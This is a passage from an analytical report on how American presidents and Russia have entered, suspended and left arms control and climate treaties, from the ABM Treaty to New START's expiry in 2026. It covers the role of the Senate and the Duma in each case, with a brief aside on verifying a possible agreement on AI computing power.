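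Opposition to the deal's terms looks like a larger cause of Trump's withdrawal than its legal form, which made it easier to act on that opposition. Obama's decision to go around the Senate also gave his opponents a second grievance, and it meant that no Republican senator had voted for the deal and had that vote to defend. A treaty would have needed at least 21 Republican votes. Trump would then have been leaving an agreement that a large part of his own party had approved only a few years before, and he might have found that harder than breaking a promise of Obama's.

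## Ratified treaties that American presidents ended

Three arms control treaties had the Senate approval that the Iran deal lacked, but American presidents ended all three without another vote in either house. Each still lasted much longer than the Iran deal, and the United States stayed in the shortest-lived one for almost 19 years.

| Treaty | Senate consent | In force for the United States | President who left | Notice required |
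| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 88 to 2, August 1972 | October 1972 to June 2002 | George W. Bush | Six months, with a statement of reasons |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 93 to 5, May 1988 | June 1988 to August 2019 | Donald Trump | Six months, with a statement of reasons |
| Open Skies Treaty | August 1993, without a roll call | January 2002 to November 2020 | Donald Trump | Six months, no reasons needed |

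### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in May 1972, on the theory that each country would build more missiles if the other could shoot them down. Each government monitored the other with satellites and radars, without inspectors, and took its complaints to a joint commission. The commission could not punish either country, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits it with keeping the two governments in touch when other diplomacy had broken down.

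The Senate's consent helped to protect the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in the 1980s. In 1985 Ronald Reagan's administration announced a new reading of the text that would have let it test missile defences in space. Sam Nunn, a Democrat who soon afterwards chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, studied the ratification record and concluded that Nixon's officials had told senators the treaty banned such tests. Congress then used the budget to enforce the original reading, withholding money from tests that it prohibited, and Bill Clinton's administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. This is probably the best example of Senate approval constraining a later president.

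George W. Bush wanted to build missile defences that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty*, he gave notice to Russia and three other former Soviet republics on 13 December 2001 because the treaty constrained the testing of missile defences. The withdrawal clause let a party leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and each party judged its own interests. Bush said that hostile governments and terrorists were seeking weapons of mass destruction. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake but did not dispute his right to withdraw. He kept to the treaty until it ended on 13 June 2002, and construction crews broke ground for interceptor silos in Alaska two days later.

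Congress put up little resistance, although Democrats controlled the Senate. Carl Levin, who by then chaired the Armed Services Committee, had drafted a provision to withhold money for tests that would break the treaty, but he dropped it from the defence bill after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Nation's *Denied Permission to Sue, Feingold Still Pushes ABM Treaty Fight* reports that Senator Russ Feingold tried and failed to open a debate on the withdrawal the following June. Thirty-two members of the House sued Bush, but a federal judge dismissed the case in December 2002, and they did not appeal. According to the Arms Control Association, the judge found that the members had suffered no personal injury and that leaving a treaty was a political question as long as Congress had not asserted itself.

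The exit had almost no effect on monitoring, because American satellites kept passing over Russia. An agreement on computing power would not have this backup, since satellites can locate a data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing.

### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors visited missile bases, watched the destruction, and kept a permanent post at the gates of one factory in each country. The treaty provided for only 13 years of inspections, which ended on schedule in May 2001, but it stayed in force for another 18 years.

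The dispute that ended the treaty developed in those years. In 2014 Barack Obama's administration publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. American intelligence officials said that Russia had flown it more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed such long flights from a fixed launcher for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Together the tests would have given Russia a banned weapon without an obviously illegal flight. Russia said that the missile could reach only 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it displayed one near Moscow. American officials did not attend, because a static display could not show the missile's range.

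Obama had kept the United States in the treaty despite the accusation. Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave, citing Russia's violation and complaining that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. In early February 2019 the United States gave its six months' notice and simultaneously suspended its obligations, on the ground that Russia was in material breach. Russia then suspended its own. The notice period therefore gave neither side much protection. Sixteen days after the treaty ended in August, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

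Congress never voted on the exit. Most Republicans supported it, and Democrats introduced bills to deny money for new missiles. In December 2019, four months after the treaty ended, Congress barred the Pentagon from using that year's funds to buy or deploy missiles that the treaty had banned, though it could still develop them.

Senators who voted for a treaty may feel obliged to defend it, but that protection weakens as they leave office. Of the 93 who approved the INF Treaty in 1988, only four were still in the Senate when Trump gave notice of withdrawal. One of them, Mitch McConnell, was the majority leader and supported the decision.

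### The Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's entire territory at short notice and share the photographs. George H. W. Bush signed it in 1992, and it had 34 members by 2020. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee expected the treaty to be "of marginal direct benefit to the United States", which already had better pictures from satellites, according to *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), a legal opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The flights were more useful to smaller allies that had no satellites of their own.

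In May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and Defense Secretary Mark Esper told Congress that Trump was withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty because Russia had violated it for years. Russia had limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, closed a 10-kilometre strip along part of its border with Georgia to flights, and refused a flight over a military exercise in September 2019. The secretaries added that Russia was using its flights to collect information for targeting American infrastructure. *ELN Live Brief on the US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (Shah, 2020) records that Pompeo said the United States might stay if Russia returned to full compliance.

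Congress had tried to delay this decision. A defence law of December 2019 required the two secretaries to notify four committees at least 120 days before the United States gave notice to the other members. When Trump signed the law, he stated that he would follow the requirement only as far as it fitted his constitutional powers. His administration informed Congress and the treaty members on the same day, 22 May 2020. The Democratic chairmen of two House committees wrote that this was a "direct violation" of the law, according to a summary of their letter by the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Congress as a whole took no formal action.

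The missing 120 days could have left the final decision to Joe Biden. If they had begun on 22 May, the six months' notice could not have started before 19 September, and the exit could not have taken effect before March 2021, two months into Biden's presidency. Biden, who had criticised the withdrawal as a candidate, could have cancelled it with a letter. Instead it took effect on 22 November 2020, less than three weeks after he won the election. Peter Jones, a former Canadian official, had proposed that the other members pause the treaty one minute before Trump's deadline and ignore the deadline until Biden took office. Diplomats in Vienna reportedly discussed the idea, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (2020), but the members did not adopt it.

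American flights over Russia and Russian flights over the United States ended, while the remaining members continued to fly over one another. A delay might not have saved American membership, since Biden's administration announced in May 2021 that it would not rejoin, citing Russia's violations. Russia left that December.

### Why a president can leave alone

The Constitution sets out how to make treaties but not how to end them. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces how the practice has changed. In 1798, with a naval war approaching, Congress passed a law declaring the treaties with France no longer binding. For most of the nineteenth century, Congress and the president shared the decision, with Congress usually authorising or instructing the president to give notice. In 1899, William McKinley's administration ended parts of a commercial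 treaty with Switzerland on its own. Franklin Roosevelt ended several agreements the same way, and by the end of the twentieth century it had become normal for presidents to act alone.

Jimmy Carter's exit from the American defence treaty with Taiwan is the only treaty exit to have reached the Supreme Court. In December 1978 Carter announced that he would recognise the People's Republic of China and end the treaty, which allowed either party to leave on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district judge ruled that Carter needed the approval of either two thirds of the Senate or a majority in both houses. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that ruling in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) and upheld Carter's decision. Two weeks later the Supreme Court, without hearing oral argument, threw out the appeals court's judgment and ordered the case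 dismissed.

The nine justices split so badly that the case settled almost nothing about the Constitution:

- Four thought that the dispute was a political question for Congress and the president to resolve.
- Lewis Powell thought that it had come to court too early, because Congress had not formally opposed Carter. If it had, he wrote, the Court would have had a duty to decide.
- Thurgood Marshall agreed with the dismissal and gave no reason.
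- William Brennan would have upheld Carter's action, but only because ending the treaty was part of recognising Beijing, a power that belongs to the president.
- Harry Blackmun and Byron White wanted to hear full argument first.

Only one justice endorsed Carter's power to end the treaty, and for a reason that would not apply to most other treaties. In practice, though, the dismissal favoured the president. A foreign government can treat a president's notice as valid, so the notice takes effect unless a court or Congress intervenes. Judges cited the case when they dismissed later suits, including the one over the ABM Treaty.

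Until 2020 the executive branch generally claimed that a president could leave a treaty if Congress had not forbidden it, and most scholars of the subject appear to accept that. The Office of Legal Counsel went further in its Open Skies opinion, concluding that Congress could not forbid or even delay an exit. It had advised the White House of this before the notice of May 2020, and it set out its reasoning in writing that September. It argued that the Constitution makes the president responsible for carrying out treaties, and that using a withdrawal clause is one way of carrying out a treaty. It also argued that leaving requires a message to a foreign government, which only the president can send. The lawyers relied heavily on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law about how American passports described Jerusalem because it contradicted the president's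 decision not to recognise any country's sovereignty there. They also pointed out that no act of Congress had ever kept a treaty in force against a president's wishes.

The historical argument is weaker than it looks. The lawyers reported finding no earlier law meant to prohibit or delay an exit, so presidents had never had to overcome one. *Zivotofsky* also offers uncertain support, because the Court confined its ruling to the recognition of foreign governments and declined to endorse a general presidential monopoly over diplomacy. The lawyers' opinion does not bind Congress or the courts, but executive branch officials, who would send the withdrawal notice, normally treat such opinions as binding on themselves.

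The same office had objected in 1979 to a proposal that the Senate attach a condition to its consent to SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union. The condition would have required a president to get the Senate's approval before leaving the treaty. The Senate never settled the matter, because Carter asked it to put the treaty aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Such a condition would at least apply from the beginning, and a president who disliked it could refuse to ratify the treaty.

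### Koh's mirror principle

Harold Koh, a Yale professor who was the State Department's chief lawyer under Obama, argues that presidents have no general power to withdraw from international agreements on their own. In *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (Koh 2018), he proposes a "mirror principle", under which leaving an agreement should take about as much approval from Congress as joining it did. A president could end a genuine sole executive agreement without Congress, but Congress would have to take part in ending a treaty or a congressional-executive agreement. Koh argues partly that treaties, like statutes, are federal law, and a president cannot repeal a statute alone. He also thinks presidents have read far too much into *Goldwater*.

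If leaving a treaty required the same two-thirds Senate vote as joining one, 34 senators could keep the United States in. Bush would have needed 67 votes to leave the ABM Treaty in a Senate that his opponents controlled, and he would probably have lost. Ratified treaties would then be much harder to leave than any other kind of agreement, as many of their advocates already assume they are.

Koh extends the mirror principle to some agreements that Congress never approved, including the Iran nuclear deal, arguing that the president was using commerce powers that Congress had delegated. This is an odd result for the Iran deal, which most members of both houses opposed. It also makes the principle harder to apply, because someone has to decide how much support Congress gave to an agreement on which it never held a successful vote.

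Two other law professors, Sean Murphy and Edward Swaine, reply in Just Security's *Presidential Power to Exit Treaties* that no court has adopted the principle in a final ruling and that practice runs against it. Presidents have withdrawn from about two dozen agreements on their own since *Goldwater* without formal opposition from Congress. The Senate also keeps approving treaties with withdrawal clauses without reserving a role for itself in using them. Congress can override a treaty within American law by passing an ordinary statute, without two thirds of the Senate, so the law does not always require the same process for undoing a treaty as for making one.

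Their most practical objection is that if asking Congress for approval made an agreement harder to leave, presidents who wanted to keep their options open would have a reason not to ask. Some might claim ever wider powers to make agreements alone. That is a real drawback, although a foreign government worried about the next president would see the difficulty of leaving as the principle's main benefit. The principle is a proposal that no administration has accepted as law.

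### The statute on leaving NATO

In December 2023 Congress barred presidents from suspending or ending American participation in the North Atlantic Treaty, the basis of the NATO alliance, unless two thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes a law allowing it. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, also bans spending on any such decision and requires the president to notify two committees at least 180 days in advance. Its main sponsors were the Democrat Tim Kaine and the Republican Marco Rubio, who became Trump's secretary of state in January 2025.

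The law limiting a president's power to leave NATO appears to be the first American law of its kind, and no court has ruled on it because no president has tried to leave. In April 2026, Trump said he was "absolutely" considering withdrawal after the allies did not help to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). He did not announce a withdrawal in his televised address that evening.

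If a president gave notice, opponents would first have to find someone with the right to sue. Courts require a plaintiff to have suffered a specific injury, and members of Congress have lost earlier treaty cases for lack of one. An early version of the statute included a procedure for the Senate or the House to authorise a lawsuit, but negotiators removed it from the final text. The Congressional Research Service thinks a suit authorised by either house would have a better chance. Companies that lost rights under other NATO-related laws might also have the right to sue.

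A court would probably be more willing to hear the case than the justices were in 1979. Congress has now taken the formal action that Powell found missing, and in 2012 the Supreme Court held that judges can decide whether a statute intrudes on the president's foreign affairs powers. On the merits, the president would be violating an express prohibition, and courts are most sceptical of presidential claims in such cases. He could win only if the president alone had the power to leave treaties, as the Office of Legal Counsel maintains. How the current Court would decide is hard to predict. It has recognised some exclusive presidential powers that the Constitution does not spell out, including in its 2024 ruling on Trump's immunity from prosecution.

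NATO members must give a year's notice before withdrawing, so judges would at least have some time to rule. Even a ruling against withdrawal might not help the allies much, because the president would still command the armed forces and a judge would be very unlikely to order him to defend Estonia.

Some members of Congress evidently want stronger protection. Democrat Jimmy Panetta and Republican Joe Wilson introduced the NATO Shield Act in September 2026. It would require a president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal. Any step towards leaving would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it, according to Raufoglu (2026), in *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push 'NATO Shield' Bill*. This second statute would face the same constitutional objection as the first.

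### The two climate agreements

Trump has also acted to leave two climate agreements, only one of which the Senate approved. Under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, countries report their emissions and negotiate reductions. The Senate consented to the convention that October, and George H. W. Bush ratified it within days. The Paris Agreement of 2015, which operates under the convention, requires each member to set its own emissions target. Obama joined it in 2016 as an executive agreement, without a vote in Congress. His administration reasoned that the targets were not legally binding and that existing law gave him enough authority for the rest of the agreement.

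Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave the Paris Agreement, but members could not give notice during its first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. The United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Although the Senate had never approved the agreement, its withdrawal clause kept the country in for all but eleven weeks of his first term. Biden accepted the agreement again on his first day in office, and membership resumed 30 days later. Trump gave notice a second time in January 2025, when the three-year wait no longer applied, and the exit took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

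Trump also signed a memorandum on 7 January 2026 directing withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), according to the World Resources Institute's statement *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). No other country has announced that it would leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate*. The United States gave formal notice on 27 February 2026, and the United Nations' notification to the other parties, *United States of America* (2026), gives 27 February 2027 as the date of exit. As of early December 2026, the United States is out of the Paris Agreement but still a party to the convention.

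The Senate-approved convention has lasted much longer, and Trump stayed in it throughout his first term. That fits the view that ratified treaties are harder to leave, but the convention also imposes fewer obligations on its members than the Paris Agreement does and had attracted much less opposition. The Senate's consent gave the convention no extra legal protection when Trump decided to leave. Both agreements required a year's notice, and he needed nobody's permission to withdraw from either one.

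Senate consent may be more useful to a president who wants to rejoin a treaty. The law professor Jean Galbraith argues in *Rejoining Treaties* that the Senate's original resolution normally remains valid after a withdrawal, so a later president could rejoin without a new vote. Critics can answer that the Senate agreed to one ratification, which the country has since undone. No court has decided the question. According to Little Bunker (2026), Galbraith and Sue Biniaz, a former State Department climate lawyer, also list other possible ways to rejoin the climate convention. A president could ask the Senate again, ask both houses for ordinary majorities, or perhaps rely on presidential powers alone. Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so after February 2027 a president would have to rejoin the convention first.

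This route works for agreements with many members, which continue when one leaves. But the INF Treaty ended when the United States left it. The Senate's original vote on a bilateral treaty would help a later president only if the other government agreed to bring the treaty back into force.

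## New START and how Russia enters and leaves treaties

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, at the end of the longest term its text allowed. No president had withdrawn from it. The US Senate and both houses of the Russian parliament had approved the treaty, but inspections lasted only nine years, and the last one took place almost six years before the treaty expired.

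### The Senate vote and its price

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A third limit capped launchers and bombers at 800, including those not in use, so that neither side could keep a large reserve for a quick build-up.

After more than 20 hearings, the Senate consented to New START on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). That was six votes more than Obama needed, and 13 Republicans voted in favour. To win Republican votes, his administration had promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads, and he had assured Senate leaders in writing that the treaty would not limit missile defences. The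 Senate also made him promise to seek talks with Russia on shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had many more. Jon Kyl, the Republican who had bargained hardest over the money, still voted against the treaty.

The Russian parliament waited for the US Senate to approve New START, then approved it in January 2011. Its ratification law listed an American missile defence build-up among the possible grounds for leaving. The two legislatures had approved the same text with opposite views of what it implied about missile defence. This never caused a crisis, because Russia did not use that ground.

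### How the inspections worked and why they stopped

Each country could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage depots. Twice a year the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, each with its own identifying number. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts had covered to hide their design. Sampling from a chip registry would follow the same logic, though with millions of chips instead of several hundred missiles.

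The two countries carried out 328 inspections before they stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They intended the halt to be temporary.

The treaty nearly ended during the pause. Its initial ten-year term was due to end on 5 February 2021, sixteen days after Joe Biden's inauguration. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that in late 2020 Donald Trump proposed an extension shorter than the five years the treaty allowed, on condition that Russia accept a warhead freeze and new verification measures, and that Russia rejected it. Biden and Vladimir Putin then agreed on the full five years. Biden did not need new Senate approval, because the treaty that senators had approved in 2010 already contained the option. The extension clause let a new president extend the treaty within two weeks of the deadline he inherited, but it might well have expired if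 Trump had won the 2020 election.

Inspections did not resume after the treaty was extended. Talks on restarting them began in mid-2021 but produced no agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia barred inspections of its nuclear sites, citing a provision in the treaty's protocol and complaining that its inspectors lacked proper access to American sites. Washington found Russia in breach on 31 January 2023, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation records, and on 21 February Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty.

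He said Russia could not admit Americans to its nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine (Isachenkov, 2026, *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*). This was his main reason, and it had little to do with the treaty's terms. The Biden administration answered that the war did not excuse Russia from its obligations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. Either side could withdraw on three months' notice, but the treaty had no clause on suspension, and the State Department called Russia's suspension legally invalid. No court or arbitrator could settle the dispute. The treaty's joint commission could discuss it, but Russia had called off the commission's last scheduled meeting in November 2022.

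### The limits that outlived the inspections

Russia promised to stay within New START's numerical limits and to keep announcing missile launches in advance. But it ended inspections, the twice-yearly data exchange and most other notifications, as NTI's *Risky Business* describes. Washington responded with similar measures, and in June 2023 it also stopped allowing Russian inspections. The State Department described its countermeasures as reversible, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Neither side reversed its measures before the treaty expired.

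Russia kept announcing its launches under a separate 1988 agreement, which Ronald Reagan's administration had made without a Senate vote. That executive agreement was still working after Russia had abandoned most of the verification in New START, a ratified treaty, so it is a small exception to the idea that Senate consent makes agreements last. Complying requires very little, though, because a government that plans a test launch has its own reasons to ensure nobody mistakes the launch for an attack.

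The State Department concluded after the suspension that Russia had not gone far above the limits. It was less sure about 2024, judging that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it slightly at times. American officials relied on satellites and other intelligence for these judgments because inspectors could not visit bases to count weapons. An agreement on missile numbers can still work without inspectors, though less well, because satellites can detect missile silos and submarines in port.

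Legal obligation was probably not the main reason Russia kept to the limits. Russia's view was that the suspension had released it from them and that it was keeping to them voluntarily. Both countries also had a practical reason for restraint, because each could quickly add hundreds of stored warheads to its missiles and bombers if the other did so first.

### Putin's offer and the treaty's expiry

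In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired. This would have been a political commitment with no verification. The treaty could not be formally extended again because its text allowed only one extension. Trump welcomed the idea in a remark to a reporter, but Washington had still sent no formal reply when the treaty expired, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

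American experts disagreed about whether to accept. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiating team for New START, told a Senate committee that Russia could load stored warheads very quickly and that another year under the limits would stop it from "sprinting away". Charles Richard, a retired admiral who had commanded American nuclear forces, objected that an extension would prevent the United States from responding to China's growing arsenal. Breaking Defense's *New START expires* reports both arguments. Both could be true, but the two experts disagree about whether Russia or China would gain more in a single year.

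Other critics doubted Putin's good faith because his offer included no verification. The complaint was fair, but rejecting the offer did not bring inspectors back either. It also left Washington without the treaty's ban on interfering with the satellites and other equipment each side used to monitor the other.

On the day New START expired, Trump called it "badly negotiated", said it was being "grossly violated", and asked for a new treaty that could last. A president who dislikes a fixed-term treaty can wait for it to expire, so Trump did not have to do anything to end New START, not even give the kind of notice that George W. Bush gave before leaving the ABM Treaty.

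For a few days it seemed the two governments might replace the treaty with an informal understanding. At talks in Abu Dhabi, their representatives reportedly discussed keeping the limits for six months, and the Kremlin confirmed the discussion. On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would observe the limits for as long as the United States did. But six days later Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, was asked about a deal and replied "I know of no such agreement", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The two militaries did agree to restore a high-level channel closed since 2021.

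Little has happened since. In June, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said Moscow had noticed American signals about possible talks but that there was no dialogue, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set no timetable and, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted, contained no steps towards limits on weapons. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

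Asked the next day whether arms control talks would follow, Ryabkov said the meeting might become a starting point, but there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with Washington alone or among all three countries (RIA Novosti, *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям*, 2026). At the start of December, the United States was not negotiating over nuclear arms with either Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

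### What Russian law requires

On paper, the Russian parliament has more control over leaving treaties than Congress does. The rules are in a statute that President Boris Yeltsin signed in July 1995, the Russian Federation's *О международных договорах Российской Федерации* (1995), or law on international treaties. As passed, it requires a federal law to ratify any treaty that:

- needs new or amended federal laws, or sets different rules from existing ones;
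- concerns basic human rights;
- settles a border;
- concerns the basis of relations with another state, Russia's defence capability, disarmament, arms control, or international peace and security;
- gives some of Russia's powers to an international body, or makes that body's decisions binding on Russia.

Parliament must also approve any other treaty whose parties have agreed that it needs ratification. The State Duma, the lower house, votes first, and a majority of its 450 members is enough. The bill then goes to the Federation Council, the upper house. If it passes there, the president signs the law and then the instrument of ratification, the formal notice to the other government that Russia accepts the treaty. The executive can make less important agreements without a vote.

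The body that accepted a treaty must also end or suspend it, so leaving a treaty ratified by federal law requires another federal law. In urgent cases the president can suspend a treaty himself, but he must inform both houses immediately and send the Duma a bill confirming the suspension. If the Duma rejects the bill, the treaty resumes immediately. During a suspension, officials must avoid doing anything that could prevent the treaty from resuming.

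Russia's procedure is close to the mirror principle that Harold Koh proposed for the United States, except for its shortcut for urgent cases. The Duma appears never to have used its power to revive a treaty that the president had suspended.

The law also allows Russia to apply a treaty provisionally before parliament has voted, if the other parties agree. The government must then send the treaty to the Duma within six months. According to a United Nations legal volume, missing this deadline does not automatically end provisional application under international law. Inspections could therefore begin quickly, but the other side would be relying on a parliamentary vote that had not yet happened.

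### From START II to next-day votes

Parliament once used these powers to delay a treaty for years. George H. W. Bush and Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, which were the core of Russia's arsenal. The US Senate consented 87 to 4 in January 1996. In the Duma, where Communists were the largest party, opponents argued that Russia would have to scrap its best missiles and could not afford enough new ones to keep up. The Duma put off a vote in December 1998 after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and again the following spring when NATO bombed Yugoslavia.

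A friendlier Duma took its seats in January 2000 and approved START II that April by 288 votes to 131, less than three weeks after Putin won his first presidential election. The Federation Council followed by 122 to 15. In return, according to the English text of the law in the Federation of American Scientists' *START II* (2000), the government had to give the nuclear forces stable funding and report to both houses every year on their condition. Russia would also have the right to leave START II if the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. Obama later made similar concessions to the Senate for New START, with money for the weapons complex and assurances about missile defence.

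Russia also would not exchange instruments of ratification for START II until the United States ratified a set of 1997 agreements, some of which clarified and preserved the ABM Treaty. Bill Clinton never sent those agreements to the Senate, where many Republicans wanted to end the ABM Treaty. START II therefore never entered into force. On 14 June 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

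Parliament has moved much faster under Putin.

| Decision | First step | Final parliamentary vote | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve START II | Presidents signed it, January 1993 | April 2000 | More than seven years |
| Suspend the treaty on conventional forces in Europe | Putin's decree, July 2007 | November 2007 | Four months |
| Approve New START | Presidents signed it, April 2010 | January 2011 | Nine months |
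| Extend New START | Biden and Putin agreed by telephone, 26 January 2021 | 27 January 2021 | One day |
| Suspend New START | Putin's speech, 21 February 2023 | 22 February 2023 | One day |
| Revoke ratification of the nuclear test ban | Putin raised the idea, 5 October 2023 | 25 October 2023 | 20 days |

The suspension of New START is stronger evidence than its extension that Russia's parliament lacks independence. Speed alone does not prove this, because extending the treaty was sensible and the deadline was urgent, so a free parliament might have approved it just as fast. But both houses also took only one day to suspend the last treaty limiting the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, and the law they passed gave up part of parliament's own role by letting the president alone decide when Russia would resume participation.

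For a foreign government, a vote in the Duma is now mostly a sign of what the Russian president wants. The American weakness is that, although Congress is independent enough to resist a president who wants to leave a treaty, American practice does not normally require him to seek its approval.

### Long suspensions and late exits

Russia often stops carrying out an agreement long before it formally leaves. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, artillery and aircraft across the continent and let members inspect one another's bases. Putin suspended it by decree in 2007, using the urgent procedure, and the Duma confirmed his decision by 418 votes to none. Russia stopped accepting inspections that December. It did not leave the treaty until November 2023, nearly 16 years after it stopped carrying out its obligations.

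Russia also suspended its agreement with the United States on surplus plutonium. In 2000 the two countries each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, enough for thousands of bombs. The Russian parliament ratified the agreement in 2011, whereas the United States had joined it as an executive agreement without a Senate vote. Putin suspended it in October 2016. He had a real complaint about the agreement itself, because the United States wanted to dilute and bury its plutonium instead of burning it in reactors as the text required. But Russia's conditions for resuming included an end to American sanctions and a smaller American military presence in eastern Europe. The Russian parliament voted in October 2025 to formally withdraw from the agreement, and Putin signed the law on 27 October. By then it had been suspended for nine years, longer than it had operated.

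A government gains several advantages by suspending a treaty instead of leaving it. Suspension takes effect at once, while leaving New START would have required three months' notice. Russia can also offer to resume participation in return for concessions on other subjects, and it can still claim to be a party to the treaty. Measuring durability by the number of years a treaty stays in force therefore overstates how durable Russia's commitments are.

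The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a slightly different case because it has never entered into force. The United States signed it in 1996, but the Senate voted it down in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000. In October 2023 Putin suggested that Russia could match the American position by revoking its ratification, and the Duma agreed by 415 votes to none. Russia remains a signatory, still hosts monitoring stations, and says that it will not test unless the United States does. Other countries lost no inspections because of the change, but it showed that Russia regards even a completed ratification as reversible.

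Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says Russia has violated at least nine arms control agreements since Putin came to power, according to Breaking Defense. That count does not directly show whether a binding agreement can survive a change of Russian leader, because Putin has been president or prime minister since August 1999. He signed the law approving START II, was prime minister when Medvedev signed New START, and later suspended New START himself. These agreements did not survive a change in his policy, above all over Ukraine.

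### What Russia gained from the Moscow Treaty

Even so, Russia has sometimes insisted on a binding treaty when Washington would have accepted something less formal. In November 2001 George W. Bush announced that the United States would reduce its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years, whatever Russia did. With Putin beside him at the White House, he said he was content with a handshake but would put the promise on paper if necessary. Bush thought formal arms negotiations belonged to the Cold War and took far too long.

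Putin wanted a written agreement. So did Joe Biden and Jesse Helms, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who wrote to Secretary of State Colin Powell in March 2002 to insist that any agreement come to the Senate as a treaty. Bush and Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty, in May 2002. The Senate approved it 95 to 0 in March 2003. The Duma delayed its vote because of the American invasion of Iraq, then approved the treaty 294 to 134 in May 2003.

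Russia got the legal form it wanted but very little else. Its negotiators had sought detailed rules for counting weapons and some assurance that the United States would not put the removed warheads into storage. The treaty, fewer than 500 words long, contained neither and had no verification provisions of its own. Either side could leave on three months' notice without giving a reason. The limit was to apply only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. New START replaced the treaty in February 2011, so the limit never took effect.

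The treaty probably did not change the size of the American arsenal either. Bush had chosen the numbers before the negotiations began, and the United States was below 2,200 by 2009, three years early. Moscow's gains were mainly political. Five months after Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, Putin could show his generals and his parliament that the United States still dealt with Russia as a nuclear equal. He also got the votes of 95 senators, which an informal agreement with Bush would not have given him. A later president who wanted to abandon the reductions would have had to repudiate the Senate's commitment as well as Bush's, although legally this would have delayed him by only three months.

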